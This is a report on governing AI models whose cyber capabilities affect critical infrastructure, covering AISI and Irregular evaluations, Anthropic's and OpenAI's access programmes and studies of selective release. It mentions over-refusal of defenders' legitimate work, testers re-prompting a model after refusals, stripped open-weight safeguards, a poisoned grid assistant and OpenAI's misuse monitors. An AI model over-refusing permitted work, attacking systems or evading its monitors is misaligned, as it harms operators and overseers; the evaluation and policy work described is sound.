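# Who should govern AI that protects or threatens critical infrastructure

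## Critical infrastructure, its owners and the AI models that affect its security

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as power grids, water works, hospitals and telecommunications networks. All of them run on software, which has flaws, called vulnerabilities, that an attacker can use to get in. Finding one could take a skilled researcher weeks. Since April 2026 a few AI developers, Anthropic first and OpenAI soon after, have had models that find and exploit vulnerabilities with little human help. An electricity company can use such a model to look for holes in its own network, and a hostile intelligence service can use it to look for ways into the same network. The people who depend on that network have a stake in who gets the model, though most of them have never dealt with the company that made it, and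 nobody has settled who should decide.

### Operators, vendors, regulators and cyber agencies

*SoK*, a survey by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) of how AI changes infrastructure risk, lists energy, water, transport, communications, health care and finance as typical sectors. The US government recognises sixteen sectors. Private companies own most of the American power system and nearly all of the country's telecommunications, while cities and local districts supply most people with water. Some hospitals are charities, and others are businesses or public bodies.

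The operators who run these systems differ enormously in how well they can protect them on their own. Small-town water utilities, rural electric cooperatives and regional hospitals run equipment that adversaries want to disrupt, but they have no security team capable of operating the most advanced AI tools, according to David Mussington's HSToday opinion piece *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*. Mussington led infrastructure security at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2024.

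Operators get most of their software from vendors, which may be large firms such as Cisco or volunteers who run an open-source project. Normally only the vendor can fix a flaw in a product, and only the operator can install the fix. A sector regulator sets and enforces rules for one kind of infrastructure. For instance, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the mandatory security standards for the main US power grid. A national cyber agency works across all sectors, mostly by warning, advising and helping, and has few powers to give orders. CISA does this in the United States and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in the UK. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 of them and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

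This arrangement is older than the AI models and gave their developers no role. Governments have since added bodies that test the models, chiefly the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the UK and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US.

### How a flaw becomes a repair or an attack

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation that the security company Irregular carried out with OpenAI, describes how OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a widely used open-source database program that allowed an attacker to corrupt the program's memory. The model then wrote an exploit, working code that uses a flaw to gain access. With it, anyone who could reach a vulnerable server over the network could run commands on that server and read the data available to it. The newest release also had the flaw. Irregular withheld the technical details and is reporting its findings to those responsible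 for the software.

The vendor then usually reproduces the fault, writes a corrected piece of code (a patch) and publishes it, and the flaw gets an entry in an international register with an identifier, a date and a measure of severity. Publication shows defenders what to repair, but it also shows attackers where to look. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites earlier research in which attacks on a flaw rose by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. A patch protects an operator only once it is installed. Mosk's data, which cover every publicly disclosed vulnerability, show when vendors fixed flaws but not whether or when users installed the fixes, a limitation shared by any measure of safety based on counting patches.

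A flaw that attackers find first and use before a fix exists is a zero-day. Work on a patch then starts only after someone detects the attack. Mosk quotes a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 from detection to patch, so a minority of flaws stay open for far longer than the typical one. These figures cover only the wait for the vendor's patch, not the time taken to install it.

The last step is slowest in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. Thapa and colleagues explain that the equipment has to run continuously, much of it is old, safety can depend on exact timing, and operators get only short windows for testing. Engineers cannot restart a turbine controller whenever a vendor publishes a fix, so they test the patch on spare equipment, if they have any, and wait for a planned shutdown that may be months away. Some equipment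 will never get a patch. ITPro reported from the NCSC's annual review that the energy sector still has systems that nobody meant to connect to the internet.

In December 2026 the NCSC advised system owners to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to take offline any legacy system they cannot scan, patch or monitor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. That is demanding for an office network. If a water utility controls distant pumping stations over a network, taking a legacy control system offline may mean sending people out to turn valves by hand.

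The first steps in finding and exploiting a software flaw are the same for defenders and attackers. Given a short instruction and access to a program, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reads the code, guesses where it might fail, tests those guesses and returns a report with a working exploit. The exploit proves to a defender that the flaw is real, and an attacker can use it in an attack. Developers can train a model to refuse suspicious requests, but a defender's request to find flaws in code can look the same as an attacker's. According to Mosk, Anthropic did not set out to build a hacking tool, and the skill came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Other developers who improve those abilities should expect their models to gain the skill too.

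An attacker can act on a single usable flaw, while a defender who finds one still needs a patch and must install it at every site. Defence is fastest where one organisation controls every step. In a two-week trial, AISI used a range of advanced models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform. It found one that allowed attackers to impersonate other users, and its staff could fix it directly.

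### What the tests have measured

AISI has produced most of the independent public evidence on these models, using two kinds of test. The first is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve hidden text. AISI grades these exercises by how much experience a person would need to complete them, where "expert" means ten years or more. No model could complete an expert exercise before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that, a year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

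Such exercises test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and the model starts with a foothold inside it. A full takeover takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs.

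These networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to, and said it could not tell how well the model would do against well-defended ones.

The range closest to infrastructure is "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part and never properly tried the industrial part. The newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. In May, Mussington wrote in HSToday that industrial systems were the one domain where models still lagged, completing an average of 1.3 steps out of 7. He proposed that governments move from monitoring to active defence when models reach 4 out of 7. If his figure refers to Cooling Tower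 or something like it, as the number of steps suggests, a model had passed his threshold within weeks at most.

AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026, every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The exact pace is very uncertain, because only six tasks in the set take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set was too easy to measure the model's limit.

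Later tests partly addressed the objection about weak targets. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days. It solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular had graded "Hard" but only 30% of the "Medium" ones, so the grades are a rough guide to difficulty. It solved none in the top grade, and Irregular reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

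AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports tests on a simulated network of a company with sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on the simulation, with help from the security firm SpecterOps in building it and from the NCSC in reviewing its defences. This time AISI did not plant a route in. Each model started with a network connection but no login for the company's systems, and had to obtain the means to control the research division's Windows machines. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

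The five hours in that headline were the fastest run. The median was 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported. The same article has the caveats, which matter a good deal:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no human or AI team watching for intruders and responding.
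- One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
- A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

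The evidence for infrastructure is indirect, because Zero Energy contains no pumps or breakers and Cooling Tower had no defenders. But attackers often reach industrial controls through the office network. Mythos Preview got stuck there in April, and models have become much better at that part. There is less data from real attacks. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, though victims may also have become more likely to suspect AI. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicted AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

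### How long a lead lasts

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it released the model only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Such a restriction is useful only while others cannot get the same capability elsewhere.

GPT-5.5, a rival model that appeared the same month, finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs in its first AISI test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In the May results, it did so in 3 of 10 runs.

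Anyone can download open-weight models, run them privately and strip out their safeguards, and the developer can never withdraw them. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Open models are also cheap to run. A full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with the older Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a somewhat weaker open model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

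The NCSC assumes a similar lag of 4 to 6 months and expects open models with Astra-like cyber skills during 2027, Help Net Security reported. That may be too early, because AISI measured the lag on models from before the jump of April 2026 and said that the lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump. The next strong open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, provides partial evidence. When AISI and CAISI tested it together in July, it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models at writing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards blocked none of the offensive work.

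Mussington thinks that comparisons between models understate the problem. In HSToday he pointed to researchers who used software to coordinate many copies of a middling open-weight model and found ten previously unknown flaws in the Chrome browser, all confirmed by Google. He argues that the surrounding software matters more than the model, so restricting Mythos is the wrong approach. His argument is persuasive for finding flaws, but the evidence is weaker for whole attacks, since GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones only up to step 11 and then stalled.

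Restricted access probably gives defenders a lead of some months. A software company that ships updates every week can do a lot in that time, but an operator that shuts its plant down once a year for maintenance may get no chance to install anything before the lead ends.

### AI inside infrastructure and AI aimed at it from outside

Operators are also putting AI into the systems they run, which raises the separate question of whether the AI itself is safe to depend on. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, argues that AI is becoming essential to managing the US power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks faster than anyone is learning to guard against its failures. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats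 they still struggle with. AI also depends on infrastructure, because it needs data centres, which need power, water and telecommunications. As AI replaces staff, fewer people remain who could step in when it fails. The paper calls for resilience standards now, before it becomes too difficult to reverse course.

Thapa and colleagues describe how such a failure might happen. A grid operator uses a vendor's AI assistant, which draws on manuals and maintenance records. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, without needing to hack the grid's controls. The assistant then recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and an engineer who is short of time accepts it.

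An operator that uses an AI assistant has chosen it, has a contract with the vendor and answers to a regulator for the result, even if the three may dispute who was at fault. But an operator does not choose the model that attacks its grid from outside, and it may be refused the use of a model that could have found the grid's flaws before an attacker did. In both cases, its regulator has no authority over the company that decides who gets access to the model. The dispute over who should govern these models is mainly about these two cases.

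## How AI developers decide who may use their strongest cyber models

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide who may use the models they build, though the US government takes part in some of the choices. The company first judges that a model is too dangerous for general release, then picks recipients, sets their terms and monitors their use, and later widens or withdraws access. Any of these decisions can hurt an operator, so it matters who makes each one, by what published criteria, and what recourse a refused applicant has.

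### When a model is too dangerous for general release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written policy on dangerous capabilities, has a level called Critical for cyber skill. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems (those deliberately secured against attack) without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a complete new attack on a hardened target when a user gives it only a goal.

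On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced, citing its own evidence, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones from V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and exploited two zero-days. In trials led by human experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as a hardened browser opened a web file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

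Browsers and operating systems run on a great many machines, including those in a utility's control room. But these were two products, and the threshold requires "many" critical systems. OpenAI described no test on industrial equipment, and Irregular reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI therefore seems to have interpreted its threshold cautiously, though the wording would equally have allowed it to wait for more evidence.

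OpenAI may still release a model that reaches Critical, but it commits to stronger safeguards and judges for itself whether they are strong enough. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it worked on these safeguards. By OpenAI's own measurements, Astra then refused 91.5% of test requests that tried to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated filters are meant to catch requests that Astra does not refuse. OpenAI concluded that it could release the model if it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group.

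Anthropic gave a different reason for holding back Claude Mythos Preview. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), general release would need safeguards strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough to allow useful work, and neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had them yet. Anthropic can lift such a restriction when it decides that its safeguards work. It did so in part with Claude Fable 5, which was a broadly available model of this class but blocked cyber work that could help attackers as well as defenders, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Since then, the question for most users has been how much of a model's cyber capability they may use.

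### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had already chosen who would get access when it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Most of them make software or equipment that many other organisations run. They include one bank but no power company, water utility or hospital. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, bringing the total to about 50.

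Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and committed to donate $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits pay for Anthropic's own product, which costs participants $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they enter and $125 per million the model produces.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. They came from several sectors that the first group had hardly covered, including power, water, health care and communications. Many were vendors. Every organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

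The 100 million figure describes most partners and is not a rule for admission, although IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* applied it to every partner. It still shows the kind of partner Anthropic was looking for. A water company with 50,000 customers could not come near that number, but a firm that makes the controllers for thousands of water companies might. Choosing partners this way makes sense if the aim is to remove as many flaws as possible, because a vendor's patch can protect every customer who installs it. It does less to address risks specific to one operator, such as an old pump controller connected to the office network, which no vendor is in a position to see.

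Anthropic did not publish how it made the estimate, what a candidate below 100 million had to show, or whom it turned down. Its June announcement gave no way to apply or to contest being left out. The company also withheld most partners' names. "We're not disclosing the specific organizations or the list of countries publicly," IDM quotes it as saying. The Financial Times reported 14 of the countries, none in Africa or Latin America. A few partners, including the data-management company Rubrik, identified themselves.

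A full list of the organizations with access to Mythos would show thieves where to look for a login, which is an argument for keeping it secret. But the secrecy also means that a hospital's board or regulator cannot find out whether the hospital's suppliers have the model unless the suppliers tell them.

In August Anthropic began letting customers on its enterprise plan use Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to scan code they owned, without giving them direct access to the model. The scans ran through a product called Claude Security, which returned a list of flaws with suggested fixes. A person had to approve each fix, and customers could not ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic reasoned that the worst risk arises when a user can steer a model directly, and that someone who receives only a patch or an alert is much less dangerous.

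### Anthropic opens applications

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on less capable models. Glasswing's partners had by July found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Under the merged programme, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced, security teams could apply for Mythos themselves, at one of three levels:

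- **Defense Access** covers investigating incidents, analysing malicious software and confirming suspected flaws. Organisations and individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- **Red Team Access** adds simulated attacks on systems whose owners have authorised them. Only organisations can apply, and each may enrol up to 75 users.
- **Specialized Access** is for high-risk testing of systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application jointly with the US government and sets no target date for an answer.

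Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current rules, which are much more specific than anything in the Glasswing announcements. For example, an electricity company that wants Red Team Access for its own staff has to show that it has a security programme, name its testing team and the team's leader, and supply its listing in a register for its sector. It also needs evidence of skill, such as recognised certificates or a redacted test report. Finally, it must attest that it runs background checks, uses phishing-resistant logins and controls outgoing network traffic, but Anthropic does not ask for documents to prove this.

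A large electricity company can probably put this file together easily, but the small-town utilities Mussington describes cannot name a testing team. Anthropic advises that Defense Access suits most operators anyway, and running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify anyone for Specialized Access.

The access tier greatly changes what the same model will do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten multistage attack scenarios. Under the safeguards for people outside the programme, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 34. So an operator with Defense Access can use the model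 to check a suspected flaw, but usually not to rehearse a whole intrusion into its network, the kind of attack AISI's cyber ranges simulate.

Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access for the models they already used, with no new review. The organisations that Anthropic had picked under its unpublished criteria therefore kept the widest access, while newcomers must pass the strictest review to get it.

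To watch for misuse, Anthropic retains the data of everyone in the programme except organisations with an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. An electricity company that uses Claude to investigate security flaws in its own network therefore leaves a record of them with Anthropic. Anthropic plans an alternative in which eligible organisations will store the data in cloud systems they control.

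A refused applicant keeps any lower tier it qualified for and may apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Anthropic does not promise refused applicants reasons in its guidance, which mentions no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an organisation enrols more users than its tier allows in Anthropic's developer console, even by mistake, all its workspaces there lose access to the programme until it is back within the limit.

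### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI's system grew out of Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme that loosens the filters on its models for defenders who prove who they are. On 7 May 2026 the company added GPT-5.5-Cyber, a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels with a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. When asked for an exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. With trusted access it wrote one but would not run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it and broke into the test machine. OpenAI trained the Cyber version mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

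Many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On 10 August OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its suite of security products, and divided trusted access into two tiers. It recommended Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security work. One of them, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was new at the time and can find zero-days and chain exploits together, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

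OpenAI gave fewer users access to Astra's full cyber functions, limiting them to what it called "a small group of alpha testers". A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies already in the trusted access scheme, but declined to name them. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might flag other users' legitimate work as misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

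In September, OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced cyber functions through Daybreak Blue next. At the end of November, Blue approval alone still left the model's standard safeguards in place, according to OpenAI's help page on Daybreak. A Blue user gets fewer refusals from Astra only if their organisation also has Red approval. GPT-6.2 Astra, the faster of the two models that solved AISI's Zero Energy, requires Red approval, and GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Red. Individuals cannot apply for Red.

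OpenAI publishes the factors it weighs but not how much each one counts. The factors are identity and trust checks, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. A rural electric cooperative protects only its own network, so it would seem to have less to offer on the last factor than a firm such as Cisco. The list does not include how many people would be harmed if the applicant's systems failed, though OpenAI may consider this as part of the intended use.

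OpenAI limits access to its strongest cyber models but also sells them. Fortune reported that the company regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Under OpenAI's rules, a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access, but outsiders cannot check whether large customers fare better than small ones without knowing who applied and who got in. The same doubt applies to Anthropic, which also charges for its models.

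OpenAI's terms for business customers limit trusted access to a customer's own staff and to uses that OpenAI has approved, and forbid helping sanctioned entities. OpenAI said in September that it monitors Astra for users with bad intentions and for unauthorised actions by the model. Classifiers scan the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task partway. OpenAI refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk, but its announcement did not explain how it rates them.

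The Daybreak help page describes no appeal for refused applicants and no procedure for withdrawing access. Approved customers can ask the support team about defensive requests that the filters blocked. On 1 February 2027, OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API, the connection through which customers' own software uses its models, less than nine months after first offering the model to defenders of infrastructure. It has told customers to move to the most capable cyber model available to them. An operator that shuts down its plant only once a year could lose access to the model before it has finished repairing the flaws the model found.

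### Reaching operators through their suppliers

OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from sharing their access, and Anthropic's basic approval covers only an organisation's own systems. But a regional hospital with no security staff needs someone else to protect its systems, so both companies have made separate arrangements for suppliers. OpenAI's partner programme lets approved firms such as Cisco and Cloudflare build its models into their products. OpenAI reviews expressions of interest and contacts the firms whose work it considers a good fit.

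On 8 October 2026, Anthropic launched the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which supplies models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that protect operational technology in power grids, water systems and transport networks (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that Glasswing had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

*Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) lists 11 founding partners. Four are consultancies (Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte and PwC), five are security companies (CrowdStrike, Dragos, Insane Cyber, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks), and two make industrial equipment (Hitachi and Rockwell Automation). The partners will use Anthropic's models, with help from its engineers, to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems.

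Hitachi, which had already joined Glasswing in June, will share its knowledge of operational technology in working groups, according to Mynavi News' *日立、Anthropicの重要インフラ向けサイバー防衛プログラムに参画* (2026). It will also use what it learns to improve the security of its own industrial products and a security service that it sells. A railway that buys from Hitachi may therefore benefit without applying to anyone, while one that buys from a rival outside the programme may not.

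In effect, Anthropic chooses the suppliers, who then choose which operators to sign as customers. Under Anthropic's general rules for security firms, a firm needs separate approval for each service it offers, its staff operate the model, and the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. If the new programme follows these rules, a water utility could have a supplier use Claude to examine its control systems but could not question Claude directly.

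Sabin reported that, at the launch, Anthropic had not specified whether partners would get the models free or who would pay for the computing, and that it was unclear how partners would test and install fixes without interrupting a utility's service. Better models do not increase the number of planned shutdowns during which a power station can install fixes.

Some public operators may get help with the cost through a separate Anthropic programme, which StateScoop reported will offer up to $15 million in credits to state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, so the programme could fund at most 150 awards of that size. Anthropic may add places for large local bodies, including special districts that support power and water.

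By early December 2026 the two companies' published arrangements compared as follows.

| Programme | Selection | Terms | Monitoring | Withdrawal | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (April to October 2026) | Anthropic picked partners whose code, if attacked, could cause a catastrophe | Security requirements, without published details | No details in the June announcement | No procedure in the June announcement | None in the June announcement |
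| Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic decides on applications, jointly with the US government for Specialized Access | Own systems only, unless Anthropic approves a service for customers; limits on users in the two upper tiers | Anthropic retains users' data, with some exemptions | At Anthropic's sole discretion if it sees a policy violation | New application after seven days |
| Daybreak Blue and Red | OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and benefit to wider security | Own staff, on systems they own or have permission to test | Automated filters and misuse detection | No procedure on the help page | None on the help page; support staff look at blocked requests |
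| Alpha testing of Astra | OpenAI picks protectors of critical infrastructure and withholds their names | No details in the September announcement | OpenAI watches how the model performs in the group, according to Fortune | No procedure in the September announcement | None in the September announcement |
| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Anthropic picks suppliers, who serve their own customers | Models, engineers and threat research; who pays for computing is unspecified | Sabin reports no details | Sabin reports no procedure | Sabin reports none |

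## What selective access does for defenders and for those without it

Anthropic and OpenAI both defend restricted access by arguing that defenders who get a model first can repair their software before attackers have anything as good. Whether this works depends on how quickly those defenders can fix the flaws they find and install the fixes. It also depends on which defenders get access, because an operator without it faces the same attackers without the same help.

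### When a head start beats open release

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the release decision as a game between an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and can release its new model to both sides at once, give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker, or withhold it from both, which leaves them with the previous model.

The defender and the attacker then race over each flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or can wait for the patch and reverse-engineer it. Each side attempts one step a week, with a chance of success that depends on the model it has. Once the attacker has an exploit, the defender can lose an amount each week proportional to the share of users who have not yet installed the patch. The developer's payoff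 is the defender's result minus a penalty for every week it keeps the model from the public.

A step with a 26% chance of success each week takes about four weeks on average. Adding up the steps, with the paper's estimates for Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, gives these average times for a single flaw:

| Developer's choice | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
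|---|---|---|
| Release Mythos to both | after 7 weeks | after 10 weeks |
| Withhold Mythos from both | after 12 weeks | after 13 weeks |
| Give Mythos to the defender first | after 12 weeks | after 10 weeks |

The defender finishes first only if it gets the model first. Open release speeds up both sides, but the attacker gains more because it has fewer steps to complete and Mythos improved most at writing exploits. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview made attacks about a quarter more frequent but left the defender's losses almost unchanged. Keeping the attacker one model behind reversed that increase and cut the defender's losses by more than a quarter.

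With two flaws to handle, the best head start was 24 weeks. It reduced the defender's damage by 3.48 units, where one unit is a week of attacks on an unpatched flaw, and the developer lost 1.2 units from the delay. But AISI found that open-weight models lag behind closed ones by about the same length of time, so a real attacker might find a substitute before the head start ended.

Landolt and colleagues could not measure the weekly odds, so they had five AI personas, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, estimate them from benchmark results. When they varied these estimates at random, a head start remained the best choice in 80 to 95% of trials. But the trials varied the numbers around the personas' own averages, so they could not show whether those averages were right. The penalty for delay is also an assumption. The ranking of the three choices is therefore more believable than the 24-week figure,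 and the researchers claim to identify a strategy, not a precise duration.

The bigger problem for infrastructure is that the game has a single defender, who always gets the AI model. In the game, all of the defender's users install the patch within nine weeks, the average for the software sector. Many infrastructure operators cannot patch that fast. The results depended most on how fast the defender writes and tests patches, so an operator that finds more flaws but cannot test fixes any faster would benefit much less from its head start.

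*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), another economic model of release decisions, does not settle how long the delay lasts. The gap between two release dates does not show how long an attacker needs to find a substitute or how long a defender needs to deploy a repair. It is also not known how much more defenders would fix if more of them could take part.

Developers can also choose a level of access between a small circle and open release. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) contrasts Glasswing with the trusted access scheme that OpenAI was then extending to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams responsible for critical software. A wider circle puts more defenders ahead of attackers but increases the risk of admitting an attacker. According to the same paper, outsiders cannot measure what a closed circle finds.

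### What changed at the firms that had Mythos

Mosk avoided that difficulty by counting the flaws that firms later published. He studied 13 firms with early access to Mythos Preview: Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. His data contain 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. His main comparison is between the six months before the launch and the six months after.

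Mosk compared these firms mainly with 267 Chinese ones, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Chinese firms make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems, and they could not have joined Glasswing because Anthropic had barred companies under Chinese control from all its models in September 2025. An American or European rival might have joined in the June expansion without anyone outside knowing. In a further test, Mosk added Russian firms, because Anthropic bars them too, but the nine he could use had published only 10 flaws between them and did not change the result.

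The method assumes that, without Glasswing, both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same percentage rate. Any extra growth at the Glasswing firms then measures the effect of access. Mosk found no significant divergence between the groups before March 2026, when partners began using Mythos, and no effect when he tested a pretend launch date a year earlier. He also checked whether China had begun to hold back reports of flaws after the launch, which would have made the Glasswing firms look better than they were. Chinese firms published more of their own flaws than before.

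Firms with Mythos increased their disclosures by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 more flaws per firm each month on a base of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which allow the most damage, rose by about 150%. The increase included both memory errors, which AI can confirm by making a program crash, and flaws such as missing permission checks, which require an understanding of what the software is supposed to do. The most direct sign that the model helped is that the firms' own security teams published an average of 4 flaws a month before they had access and 32 afterwards.

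The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, and "more than doubled" is at the top of a wide range of estimates. Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Intel and SAP, the increase up to May was only about 40%, and the statistical evidence was weaker. The Chinese firms also lacked Anthropic's ordinary models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February. When Mosk separated out that model's effect, the increase he could credit to Mythos fell to about 63%. He had to end the comparison with non-Chinese firms in May because some of them may have joined Glasswing in June. Oracle, for example, published 28 flaws a month before the launch and more than 700 from June onwards, and he could not tell whether it had Mythos.

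Finding more flaws did not slow fixes for those that outsiders reported. Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports to vendors, and ruled out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Security teams at the companies that distribute the Linux operating system did not have Mythos, but they still took a median of one day to pass on fixes. Both measures leave out unpublished flaws, of which Glasswing's partners had a large backlog.

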